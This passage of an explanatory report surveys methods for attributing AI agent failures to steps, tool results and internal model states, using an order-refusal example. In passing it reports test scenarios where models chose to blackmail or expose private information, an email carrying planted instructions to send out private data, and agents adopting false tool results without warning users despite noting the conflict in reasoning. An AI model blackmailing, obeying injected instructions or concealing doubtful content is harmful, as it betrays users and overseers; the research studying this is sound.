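Mahale also applied Shah's rule to 60 simulated runs of the chain. The rule identified the tool call as responsible in every run, but the retrieval had the largest total effect with the original chance draws in 52 of them. Mahale does not treat either answer as wrong, since the tool call is where the outcome became final and the retrieval supplied the value that the tool call carried out. Auditors therefore have to state in their reports which of the two they mean.

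Direct effects also have a weakness, because the run used to measure them may be implausible. A model that had read a price of 35 euros would be unlikely to request a check at 40. In Mahale's chain, the agent would have taken the pinned later step only one time in ten after the retrieval's value changed.

Tools that change something outside the transcript complicate the distinction. Suppose the check also places a hold on the order in the company's database. If the investigator later edits "over limit" in the transcript, the hold remains, and the agent continues in a situation that no normal run would produce. Pakhomov and Nijkamp classify the result as a direct effect of what the agent reads. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to branch off before the check, so that both the text and the database change. The difference can be large. They cite a benchmark in which coding agents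 fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but 36.5 per cent when the agents inherited the code from earlier repairs.

### Rescuing a run or removing a tool

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, make responsibility a yes-or-no matter. For each step of a failed run, a language model receives a description of the failure and proposes $K$ corrected versions of the step, three in their experiments. The system works out the rest of the run from each version and computes

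$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{the run succeeds after replacement } k \text{ of step } s_i\bigr].$$

A step's causal responsibility score (CRS) is 1 if any replacement for it makes the run succeed and 0 if none does. In the outdated price list example, the run would succeed with a corrected search that finds this year's list, or with a check request that uses the real price of 30 euros. Both steps would score 1, even though the search introduced the error. A step that caused the failure could also score 0 if the model proposed three poor corrections.

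Bonagiri and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks covering school mathematics, programming, web questions and medical browsing. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 per cent), but not all of these repairs came from true reruns. On the programming tasks the system executed the code, whereas on the two browsing benchmarks a language model predicted whether the altered run would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand on each browsing benchmark and found that 91 per cent were correct on one and 86 per cent on the other.

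The model that proposed the corrections was shown the right answer and told not to use it directly. Without the answer, performance on the web questions fell by 21 percentage points. The full method had repaired only 21.9 per cent of the failures on those questions, so most of these repairs may have depended on knowing the answer.

AgentSHAP changes much more at once, because it removes whole tools and runs the agent again from the beginning. Horovicz tested whether a tool's score predicts the effect of removing it. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same answer, removing the top-scoring tool lowered similarity by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring tool lowered it by 0.05. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, the expected tool still ranked first on six of seven prompts. The method ignores the order of calls and does not measure how tools work together.

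For the order, removing the check could give a misleading answer. The model might multiply the numbers itself and still refuse, so the check would get almost no credit even though its result led to the recorded refusal. Text similarity is also a doubtful measure here, because an approval and a refusal of the same order could share most of their wording.

### Choosing the replacement

The result of a rerun depends on what the investigator puts in place of the original step. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of replacement in the written reasoning of language models. In its test scenarios, the models often decided to blackmail someone or expose private information, and the researchers tried to deter them by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options. Sentences written by hand or taken from other runs had small and unstable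 effects. Sentences that the model itself produced at the same point, and that the researchers selected for their meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. An investigator who used only handwritten edits would therefore have underestimated the influence of the reasoning.

Removed content can also come back. Macar and colleagues found that a model often wrote an idea again after they deleted it, so they counted how many deletions it took to keep the idea out. If the investigator deletes the price list, the order agent may search again, find the same price and still refuse. This would not show that the price was irrelevant.

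Tool results are easier to replace convincingly than a model's own reasoning, because the model did not write them. The search could have returned a price list with 35 euros instead of 40, for example, but a price of minus 3 euros might test only how the agent handles an obvious error.

### How far a false tool result travels

Researchers can use the same kind of replacement to measure how strongly tool results influence agents in general. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, falsified the results of three tools for 14 models, changing only the part of each result that bore on the answer. Their adoption rate is the share of runs with a false tool result in which the agent used the false content in its final answer. Their override rate is the same share, but only for questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

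| Tool | What the researchers falsified | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The answer to a factual question, replaced with a plausible wrong one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent (a second language model) | One main claim in a summary of a document | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | The size of a calculated number, often with its sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is better evidence of the tool's influence because it largely rules out outdated knowledge as an explanation. Some of the false search answers, such as the name of a former chancellor, had once been true, and a model with outdated knowledge might have given them anyway. The effect also appeared in larger models. Four of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, had override rates of 33 to 40 per cent in the search test.

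False results lowered accuracy more when a task needed two tools. Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required looking up a fact, by search or through a sub-agent, and then calculating with it. Average accuracy was between 98.4 and 98.8 per cent when both tools returned correct results, and fell to between 19.8 and 26.2 per cent when both returned false ones.

These experiments are also evidence against judging influence by an agent's written reasoning. Even when two Qwen models adopted a tool's false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of runs and the correct value in 64 to 73 per cent. Someone reading that reasoning might well have concluded that the model had rejected the tool's result. Across all the models, only 4.2 per cent of the final answers that adopted false content from search or code included a warning to the user.

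Where a false value enters the run can also matter. With the code interpreter, six models adopted 40.2 per cent of false results that arrived through a tool call, but 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same output and 3.8 per cent when it appeared under a heading for background information. The differences were much smaller for search and sub-agents. The three set-ups also differed in the agent's access to tools, so the label alone may not explain the gap. Even so, an investigator who wants to know how the order agent responds to the check should change the check's actual result rather than paste a different verdict into the user's message.

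### Testing a diagnosis against a placebo

A rerun can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the change. The agent may simply have better luck the second time. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo, as in a drug trial. Their benchmark scores language models on how well they diagnose failed runs, and its post-hoc track works as follows:

1. The diagnosing model reads the complete failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. It can't send the agent instructions, because the system discards or shortens free text.
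2. The system restores the exact state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times.
3. The system returns to the same state, carries out the agent's original action and again lets the agent continue five times. This is the placebo.
4. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo.

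The runs come from a simulated online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. The simulation is deterministic, so the system can restore any earlier state exactly. A program checks whether the final records are right. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures that the agents repeated on most fresh attempts and rarely avoided by luck. These runs averaged 66 steps.

Causal repair across the 13 diagnosing models ranged from +32.3 to +51.3 points, with Grok 4.7 scoring highest (95 per cent interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that any one model diagnoses better than another.

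The placebo made a large difference to the scores. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's original action at a random step, the agent still succeeded in 27.7 per cent of continuations. After subtracting the placebo, the causal repair of this empty treatment was −0.6, close to zero, as expected. CausalFlow has no such control. If every rerun had an independent 27.7 per cent chance of success, a step with three useless replacements would still earn a responsibility score of 1 about 62 per cent of the time. Luck plays a smaller part in the data for SymTrace, a system that reconstructs runs from logs, where unguided reruns repaired only 6.9 per cent of failures.

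Canale and Soulis also tested the shortcut of always blaming the last step. In older benchmarks, where people or models label the step that caused each failure, this shortcut matches the label 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, offer an explanation for this pattern in their own data. In most of their failures, the agent took no harmful action but left something out, so the label falls where it gave up, near the end. To see whether the shortcut also produces repairs, Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step of every run, though it could still choose the new action. Its causal repair fell from +45.2 to +28.1 points.

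Agreement with the other models about which step to name was also a poor guide to repair. GPT-6 Astra matched the other models' most popular choice on 87 per cent of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for causal repair.

These results rely on exact restoration, which is possible because the retailer is a simulation. One small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. The placebo would work just as well for other agents, but their scores might be quite different.

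### An effective repair need not be the original cause

One failed run from *ReplayRCA* shows how many different repairs can work. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and ended without sending a correct email. The 13 diagnosing models proposed four different changes:

| Step changed | Replacement | Successes after the repair | Successes after the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
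| 43 | Send a corrected email (nine models) | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up one particular order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Change the amount of a refund (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The agent could recover if it received more information at step 34 or if the right email went out at step 43. Canale and Soulis describe a simpler case, in which an agent skips the company's policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would repair the run, and so would correcting the amount at step 40. The error originates at step 5, but *ReplayRCA* accepts either step as an answer because it measures whether a correction works.

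The outdated price list is a similar case. An engineer could correct the price in the check request and get this order approved, but the next order would fail in the same way if the old list stayed in the company's documents. To find the origin of the error, the engineer has to find the earliest point where a wrong value entered and confirm with reruns that correcting it changes the outcome. The original refusal was correct, so there is nothing to repair. The auditor needs a change such as setting the price to 35 euros, which shows what the decision depended on without implying that any step was faulty.

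Sometimes a failure can't be traced to a single faulty step. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 failed runs from a benchmark that labels the decisive error, meaning a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. They considered the label uncertain in 14 of the 29. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans in one session, each with its own mistake. They therefore proposed a separate correction for each plan and reran the agents three times from the point of each correction.

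A failed rerun does not rule out the changed step as the cause of the original failure. In tests on those benchmark tasks, 16 of 99 corrections made the run succeed in at least two of three attempts, and 21 had little effect even though the agents carried them out. Another five brought the run closer to success. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the new instruction. In one case, Ma and colleagues told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but it could scroll only one screen at a time. After they gave it a suitable tool, the same kind of correction worked. The tests had no placebo, so some of the successful corrections may have succeeded by chance.

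Other failures build up gradually. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, using 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. The failed runs strayed further from the set of tools that most successful runs had used, but the gap was not detectable in the first half of a run and became significant only at the three-quarter mark. After a call to a tool outside that set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee compared existing runs and did not change any steps, so something else may have caused both the straying and the failure. But if the calls do compound, correcting any one of them may change the outcome little, even though together they caused the failure.

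## Explaining a tool's influence from inside the model

Rerunning the agent with lower prices in the price list shows that the price affected the refusal, but not how the model picked 40 from its input or what would have made it pick another number. Unless a tool changes something outside the transcript, its result can affect the agent's message only through the model's computation, so part of the explanation must be inside the model.

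Another advantage of working inside the model is that it does not require calling the pricing service or sending an email. An investigator who has the exact input of a recorded model call can run the same model on it again and recompute the activations. This requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private for their strongest models, so the studies below examine models with published weights, most of them small by current standards.

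### Which parts of a run made an action likely

The least intrusive approach uses only the probabilities that the model gives to its own output. *The Why Behind the Action* splits a trajectory into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$, each a single model output or a single observation, and reveals them to the model one at a time. After each component, the researchers compute how likely the model is to produce the recorded action $a$. The component's score is the gain

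$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the action is the check request with quantity 3 and price 40. Given only the user's request, the model would have to guess the price, so it might give the action a probability of 0.001. After the search result, the probability might be 0.9. The search result would then score $\log 900$, or about 6.8, while the search request before it would score about zero.

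Both documents arrived in the same search result, so this score can't separate the price list from the shipping note. The method therefore goes on to score each sentence $s$ in the important components with two quantities. "Drop" is the fall in log-probability when the researchers remove the sentence. "Hold" is the log-probability given the sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the full context $C$. When the two are added, the full context cancels out:

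$$\text{score}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \text{ without } s).$$

The score therefore compares the sentence on its own with everything except the sentence. This helps when two documents give the same price. Removing either one changes nothing, but the price alone still makes the request more likely than a sentence about delivery does. The drawback is that the agent would never receive a sentence without the user's request or the tool descriptions.

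The researchers tested the method on eight runs they constructed with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024. In one run, a finance assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a 1,000-dollar chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user described earning money with an expensive laptop. In another run, an email contained planted instructions to send out private data, and the sentence containing them scored highest.

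Five people also marked the sentences they thought had led to each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had chosen. The method's top sentence was among them 93.75 per cent of the time, compared with 81.25 per cent for removal alone. These figures are multiples of one sixteenth, so the gap is probably two test items. The labels are also people's opinions about what influenced a model. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides shared labels for the components of longer runs, which should at least make methods easier to compare.

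### Tracing one token back to the documents

Likelihood scores require a separate computation for each component or sentence. Relevance propagation scores every input token in one backward pass. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used it to explain why a model wrote one token and not another. They start from the difference between the two logits,

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{token written}) - \ell(\text{alternative}),$$

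and divide it among the internal states that produced it, layer by layer, until they reach the input. Where the model adds up contributions, the division is simple. If three earlier states contribute 6, −2 and 1 to a difference of 5, each gets its own contribution as its relevance. A state that feeds several later ones collects a share from each.

In the outdated price list example, the investigator would ask why the model wrote 40 instead of 30. Positive relevance marks the text that favoured 40, presumably the line in the price list, and negative relevance marks any text that favoured 30. The investigator could instead compare 40 with the opening words of a request for a manager's approval to find out why the model chose the check at all, which might lead to a different document.

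Most steps inside a neural network are not simple sums, so the method treats each one as linear around its recorded values, which makes the relevance scores approximations. In the variant that Tan and colleagues chose, the scores also need not add up to the logit difference, and this problem is more serious when an investigator wants to combine scores along a path. Masking an average of about two top-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from preferring the wrong token, which is some evidence that the scores find real influences.

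It was much harder to find a suitable pair of tokens. Tan and colleagues collected failures from four benchmarks. Four language models each proposed the earliest wrong token, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The alternative token had to put the run back on a correct course, and its logit had to be lower by more than 1. Most failures did not yield such a pair:

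| Benchmark | Task | Average input (tokens) | Failures | Failures with a clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long agent tasks | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

That leaves about 51 of the 300 agent failures as candidates for explanation. All the failures came from Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights or fewer, and a failure that builds up over many steps may have no single wrong token. Tan and colleagues judged by eye whether the scores offered a clue in the remaining cases. They found one in most of the GAIA2, IFEval and EvalPlus cases, and the most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. For example, when an instruction ruled out commas, the smallest model gave almost no weight to the word "commas" and used a comma. Many of the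 MATH failures remained unexplained.

Some errors became clearer only when Tan and colleagues also recorded how relevance moved between layers, which produces an attribution graph. Each node is the model's internal state for one token at one layer, and each edge carries the relevance passed between two states. To keep the graphs manageable for long inputs, they reduced the many numbers in each state to a single score. They suspect this reduction hides the details behind arithmetic mistakes, such as a wrong digit in a power.

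### What the graphs show about retrieved text

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, built more detailed graphs to find out why models give wrong answers even when the retriever supplies useful documents. The models are transformers, in which attention layers that move information from earlier tokens to later ones alternate with feed-forward layers that process each token's state separately. Guo and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers with transcoders, which are trained to express a layer's output as a sum of a few learned features. They also fixed the attention pattern (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) at its recorded values. The substitute model is then linear in its features, so contributions to its answer can be added up exactly, though the result is not exact for the original model.

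Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph can show that information flowed from the price list to the token "40", but not why the model attended to the price list. If the shipping note led the model to attend to one line of the list instead of another, the graph would not show that influence. This is a serious gap, because much of what a model does with retrieved text is choose among documents.

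Guo and colleagues compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from LLaMA-3 8B on each of three sets of questions that require information from several passages. Correct answers had deeper graphs, in which information passed through more intermediate states and spread over more of them. Incorrect answers had shallow, fragmented graphs that depended on a few hubs. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern. A classifier trained on the graphs was 11.5 per cent more accurate at spotting wrong answers than the model was when asked to judge its own answers.

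They then made a set of 667 questions whose documents mixed useful passages with misleading ones. In the early layers, correct answers were associated with more processing of the question, and wrong answers with an early shift to text that merely resembled it. To test this, they increased attention among question tokens in the early layers by 50 per cent and halved attention to the documents in those layers. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the emerging answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent. This suggests that the pattern contributes to the errors, although they compared the modified model only with the original, not with other ways of adjusting attention.

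This study is less useful to an auditor than to an engineer. A shallow graph is a warning that an answer may be wrong, based on a pattern across a thousand cases, but it doesn't identify which document misled the model in a particular case.

### Where the internal trail reaches the tool

Attribution inside an agent's model has to stop at each tool call. Tracing the refusal backward leads to the words "over limit", which the check returned. The price list was also in the model's input when it wrote its final message, but the list affected the refusal through the check's code, and the model's activations contain no trace of that calculation.

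The likelihood method could even get the sign wrong. Suppose the agent's instructions mention the limit of 130 euros but not the tax. Three units at 40 euros come to 120, so the price list would lower the model's estimate of the chance of a refusal until the verdict arrived. The method would then give the list a negative score, although the refusal depended on it.

An investigator can avoid this error by combining methods. Relevance propagation or likelihood scores link the refusal to "over limit". The tool's code links "over limit" to the arguments 3 and 40. A second internal analysis, of the earlier model call, links 40 to the price list. The explanation is correct only if all three links are, and establishing the middle one requires the tool's source code or reruns of the tool.

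### The decision to call a tool

The methods so far explain particular words. Several studies instead look for an internal state that represents the choice to use a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* studied Qwen3-8B, which starts every tool call with a special marker, so its first token determines whether it calls a tool or answers directly. The researchers wrote 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb. For example, the model called a tool when the verb was "write" and answered in text when it was "discuss".

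They used 300 pairs to locate the decision and 200 to test the result. When they copied the model's internal state at layer 24, just before the first output token, from a "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt, the model called the tool every time. The tool-call vector is the average difference between the two states:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\bigl[h(\text{call prompt}_i) - h(\text{text prompt}_i)\bigr],$$

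where $h$ is the list of activations at that point. The researchers then added the vector in cases where the model had answered in text, and subtracted it where the model had called a tool:

| Setting | Adding it produced a call | Subtracting it prevented a call |
|---|---|---|
| New coding prompts of the same kind | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Long customer-service runs with 16 to 43 tools | 70.0% | 36.7% |
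| Requests with no instruction to act | – | 93.1% |

A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5 per cent of the decisions in the long runs, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. But the vector is much weaker in real agent runs than on the prompts that produced it, and the researchers had kept only pairs in which the verb reliably changed the outcome. The mechanism recurred in seven models, but in Granite 3.3 8B the vector changed only 43 per cent of decisions about new kinds of tool.

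The most useful finding for an investigator is that the model's tendency to call tools came mainly from the part of the prompt that explains how to format a tool call. On neutral requests, the model called a tool with an average probability of 0.85. When the researchers removed the formatting instructions, the probability fell almost to zero, and those instructions alone brought it close to 1. Verbs such as "discuss" activated features that suppressed the tendency, while verbs such as "write" mostly left it in place. If the same holds for the order agent, it may have requested the check largely because of text that the harness puts in every prompt, and it would be a mistake to look for a cause among the retrieved documents.

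The vector does not determine which tool the model calls or with what arguments. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) addresses the choice of tool. For each tool, it averages the model's internal states over two or three sample requests. The average closest to a new request's state predicts the tool, and adding the difference between two averages switches the model from one tool to the other. Making this change in the last layer affects only the first token, so a weather request steered toward get_news still ends in get_weather because both names start with "get".

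Steering shows that a direction can change a decision, but not that it normally does. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) found, in five models, a direction that raised the tool-call rate from near 0 to near 1. But only fixing the model's existing activity along that direction at chosen levels did not reproduce the full range. Adding a large vector may therefore push the model into states that it rarely reaches by itself.

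### Information the model holds but may not use

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* used one to test whether Qwen3-32B represents the links between tool calls in its own run, which would let an investigator read part of the hybrid graph directly from the model. For each pair of calls in 105 customer-service runs, the probe predicted whether the earlier call's output supplied an argument of the later one. Of the 1,129 pairs, 286 had such a link.

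The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a classifier given only the positions of the calls and 0.830 for one also given the tool names and the overlap in wording. So the activations add information, though much of the graph is predictable from the order of the calls.

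The probe seems to detect the structure of the run, not the values passed along it. When the researchers replaced an identifier in a tool's result with another valid one, the predicted graph hardly changed. When they emptied a result, so that the agent had to change its plan, the graph changed in about half of the runs. However, a later call would have used only 32 of the 120 replaced identifiers, so the comparison is less clear than it looks.

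The researchers also replaced the model's state at the earlier call with a state from a different run. The probe's predictions at a later point moved slightly toward the other run's structure, but the agent's next call never changed. The model's activations therefore contain information about dependencies, but there is no sign that this information guides its actions. An auditor who found a link between the search and the check in these activations would know that the model represented the link, but not whether the price list determined the refusal.

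The links are also limited to copied text. The researchers labelled a pair as linked if at least four consecutive characters of the first output reappeared in the second call's arguments. The price "40" is too short to count by itself. A unit price worked out from a price per dozen would not count, and neither would a shipping note that changed which tool the model called.

### Spread-out causes and shifting baselines

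Studies of the tool-call vector and of retrieved text start with carefully matched examples. Aghzal and colleagues argue that such examples are rarely available for agents. They also argue that the usual methods rely on three assumptions that don't hold for agents: that a few components or input positions cause a behaviour, that a stable baseline exists for comparison, and that everything relevant happens inside the model.

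Their evidence comes from running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a web agent on live sites. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page, and they counted an action as hallucinated if it was not on the list. Of the 2,071 actions the model took over 300 episodes, 32.6 per cent were hallucinated. When asked to find a particular car on a dealer's website, for example, the model tried to type into a search box that didn't exist. It seemed to settle on a sensible general plan without checking that the page allowed it.

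Aghzal and colleagues looked for the source of hallucinated actions by disturbing the model's components one at a time. They multiplied the output of each feed-forward layer by ten and added noise to each attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. Some changes produced invalid actions, but these were nonsense strings, unlike the natural errors. Changing several components together worked little better. The best combination corrected 8.9 per cent of the hallucinated actions and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid ones. Because valid actions are twice as common, the net gain is only about 1.3 actions in every hundred.

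The responsible part of the input was also hard to identify. Disturbing the list of actions had by far the largest effect on the model's choice, but this did not show which property of the list caused the error. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element earlier in the run and could recover it from its history when the researchers scrambled the list. The responsible text therefore differed between steps.

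The baseline problem affected even the first step of the edited runs. Aghzal and colleagues had removed the model's valid action to try to cause a hallucination on an almost identical page. The model hallucinated on only 38 per cent of the edited pages and picked another valid action on the other 62 per cent. Tan and colleagues had much the same problem, finding clean token pairs for only 17 per cent of the agent failures.

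A probe was more successful, distinguishing upcoming hallucinations from valid actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Another probe found a direction in the activations slightly later, as the model began to specify the page element. Moving the activations along this direction corrected 85 per cent of the hallucinations and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid actions. At those rates, the share of hallucinated actions would fall from about 33 to 10 per cent. Such a large effect from a single direction is evidence that something about the failure can be localised. But when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of structured data, the share of hallucinations corrected fell to 58 per cent. The direction also does not identify which part of the page caused the error.

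The study covers one small model from 2024 and one kind of failure, as Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge. Some agent decisions are easier to isolate. In the order example, an investigator can change "40" to "35" in the price list and keep every other word, which gives the kind of matched pair that the web pages lacked. Copying the model's state at the price from one version into the other would then show which parts of the network carry the number to the check request. Later in the run, the two versions no longer match, because they get different verdicts and write different messages.

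### The closed-system objection

The third assumption matters most for tools. Aghzal and colleagues point out that a website may behave differently after an update or during maintenance, so two identical computations in the model can have different outcomes. A method that examines only the model can't account for the difference. Likewise, if the company raised its limit to 150 euros, the model would compute exactly the same request for the check, but the order would pass.

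Their experiment doesn't test this objection, because a hallucinated action is an error in the model's output whatever the website does next. The later version of the paper argues only that causes are spread out and that baselines shift. The objection is still logically correct, but an investigator who has the tool's code can fill in the missing part. If the tool is a live service with hidden code, nobody can fill it in by examining the model.

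Aghzal and colleagues also respond to the view that observing an agent's behaviour is enough. They argue that behaviour shows when an agent fails but not why, and that testing may miss rare failures that an internal warning sign could catch. Their probe supports the point about warnings, but gives less support to the claim that internal methods can explain why an agent fails.

### Does looking inside help predict what an edit would do?

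An explanation of the refusal should help someone predict what would happen if the price list or the shipping note changed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and its fellows programme, tests whether interpretability tools help with this kind of prediction. Its system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of many prompts and uses a language model to flag surprising behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

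In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function that returns random numbers. It did so in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers turn each such edit into a question about whether it would change the model's behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed by at most 15.

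Claude Opus 4.8 then had to answer the questions. In the baseline condition it read only the transcript. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few learned features, each with a short label.

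None of the three tools made predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and it did not change when Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings. The tools' output altered the predictions, but it misled the predictor about as often as it helped. The output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. A description of the order agent's activations might likewise mention "price" and "refusal", which are both already visible in the transcript.

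The test does not cover everything in this section. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering and allowed only tools that read activations, since a predictor that could change them might run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The transcripts were mostly ordinary conversations, with only about 9 per cent from agents, so the study provides little direct evidence about tool results. Karvonen and colleagues add that the behaviours were simpler than those Anthropic examines before releasing a model, and that the same tools had helped auditors find hidden behaviour in specially trained models. Even so, they recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

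Reading the transcript works better in simple cases like the order than in runs where the text is misleading, such as when an agent's reasoning questions a false tool result but its answer adopts it. Internal evidence has more to add in those runs, but the test did not examine them separately.

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would have changed their own earlier response. The trained models did substantially better than the untrained ones, even when asked whether removing a planted hint would change an answer, a type of question that was not in the training data. Training models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour had weaker and mixed results. An auditor could therefore ask a model trained on yes-or-no questions whether it would still have refused the order without the shipping note, then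 delete the note and rerun the agent to check.

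## Whether scores for the parts combine into a score for the whole

An auditor who has used the methods above may have a score for every link between the price list and the refusal. One score connects the check request to the price list, another connects the verdict to the price and the quantity, and a third connects the final message to the words "over limit". The auditor could multiply these scores and report how much the price list contributed to the refusal. The chain rule justifies such a multiplication inside a neural network, but across a hybrid graph the auditor has to choose a rule for combining the scores, and the result can be wrong even if every score is right.

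### Passing shares back through a series of models

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) presents a rule for chains in which one model's output is an input to the next. In its example, one company computes a fraud score for a loan applicant, another computes a credit score, and a bank's model combines both scores with its own data. An explanation of the bank's model alone would show that the credit score mattered, but not what that score was based on.

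Their method, DeepSHAP, starts at the last model and works backward. Each stage can be a linear model, a set of decision trees or a neural network, and each uses an attribution method suited to it. The only requirement is that the shares add up to the change in that stage's output compared with a baseline. The rescale rule then connects the stages. Let $m$ be a number passed between two stages and $m'$ its value in the baseline case. If $\phi_i(m)$ is input $i$'s share of the difference $m - m'$, and $C(m)$ is the credit that $m$ received from the later stages, input $i$ gets

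$$C_i = \sum_m \phi_i(m)\,\frac{C(m)}{m - m'}.$$

The fraction is the credit per unit of change in $m$. It resembles a derivative, but it is measured over the whole change from the baseline to the actual value, so a flat stretch around the actual value does not make it zero. If $m$ equals $m'$, the rule sets the fraction to zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that the shares at every stage add up to the change in the final output, and that the shares are exact Shapley values if every stage is linear. Otherwise the shares are approximations. In an earlier paper on the method, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) describe passing nonlinear credit back linearly as "clearly an approximation".

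They tested DeepSHAP on a simulated version of the loan pipeline with 22 inputs. Masking the five inputs with the largest shares changed the predictions about as much as masking the top five from the best methods that rerun the whole pipeline, and DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster. The companies would only have to exchange shares and agree on the baselines, and could keep their models private from one another. The order agent's outside pricing service could likewise return a total of 144 euros along with the shares for price and quantity, and keep its code private.

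### A correct sum with a wrong split

The order shows how wrong the approximation can be. Compared with the baseline of 2 units at 30 euros, the total rose from 72 to 144 euros, and the Shapley shares of that rise were 30 euros for the price and 42 euros for the quantity. The limit check's verdict rose from 0 to 1, so the total gets a credit of 1, or 1/72 for each euro of the rise. The rescale rule multiplies each share by 1/72, which gives the price 30/72, or 0.42, and the quantity 42/72, or 0.58.

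The exact Shapley values of the verdict are different. Raising only the price brings the total to 96 euros, and raising only the quantity brings it to 108. Neither total exceeds the limit of 130, so whichever change comes second causes the refusal. Each change comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

The rescale rule misses this because it uses the check's results only at 72 and 144 euros, and the exact calculation also needs the results at 96 and 108. The rule's answer would be the same for any limit between 72 and 144:

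| Limit (euros) | Price raised alone (total 96) | Quantity raised alone (total 108) | Exact shares: price, quantity | Rescaled shares: price, quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | within limit | within limit | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 100 | within limit | over limit | 0, 1 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 90 | over limit | over limit | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.58 |

With a limit of 100 euros, the higher price makes no difference in either order, but the rule still gives it a share of 0.42. Every pair of shares in the table adds up to 1, so a correct sum does not show that the split is correct.

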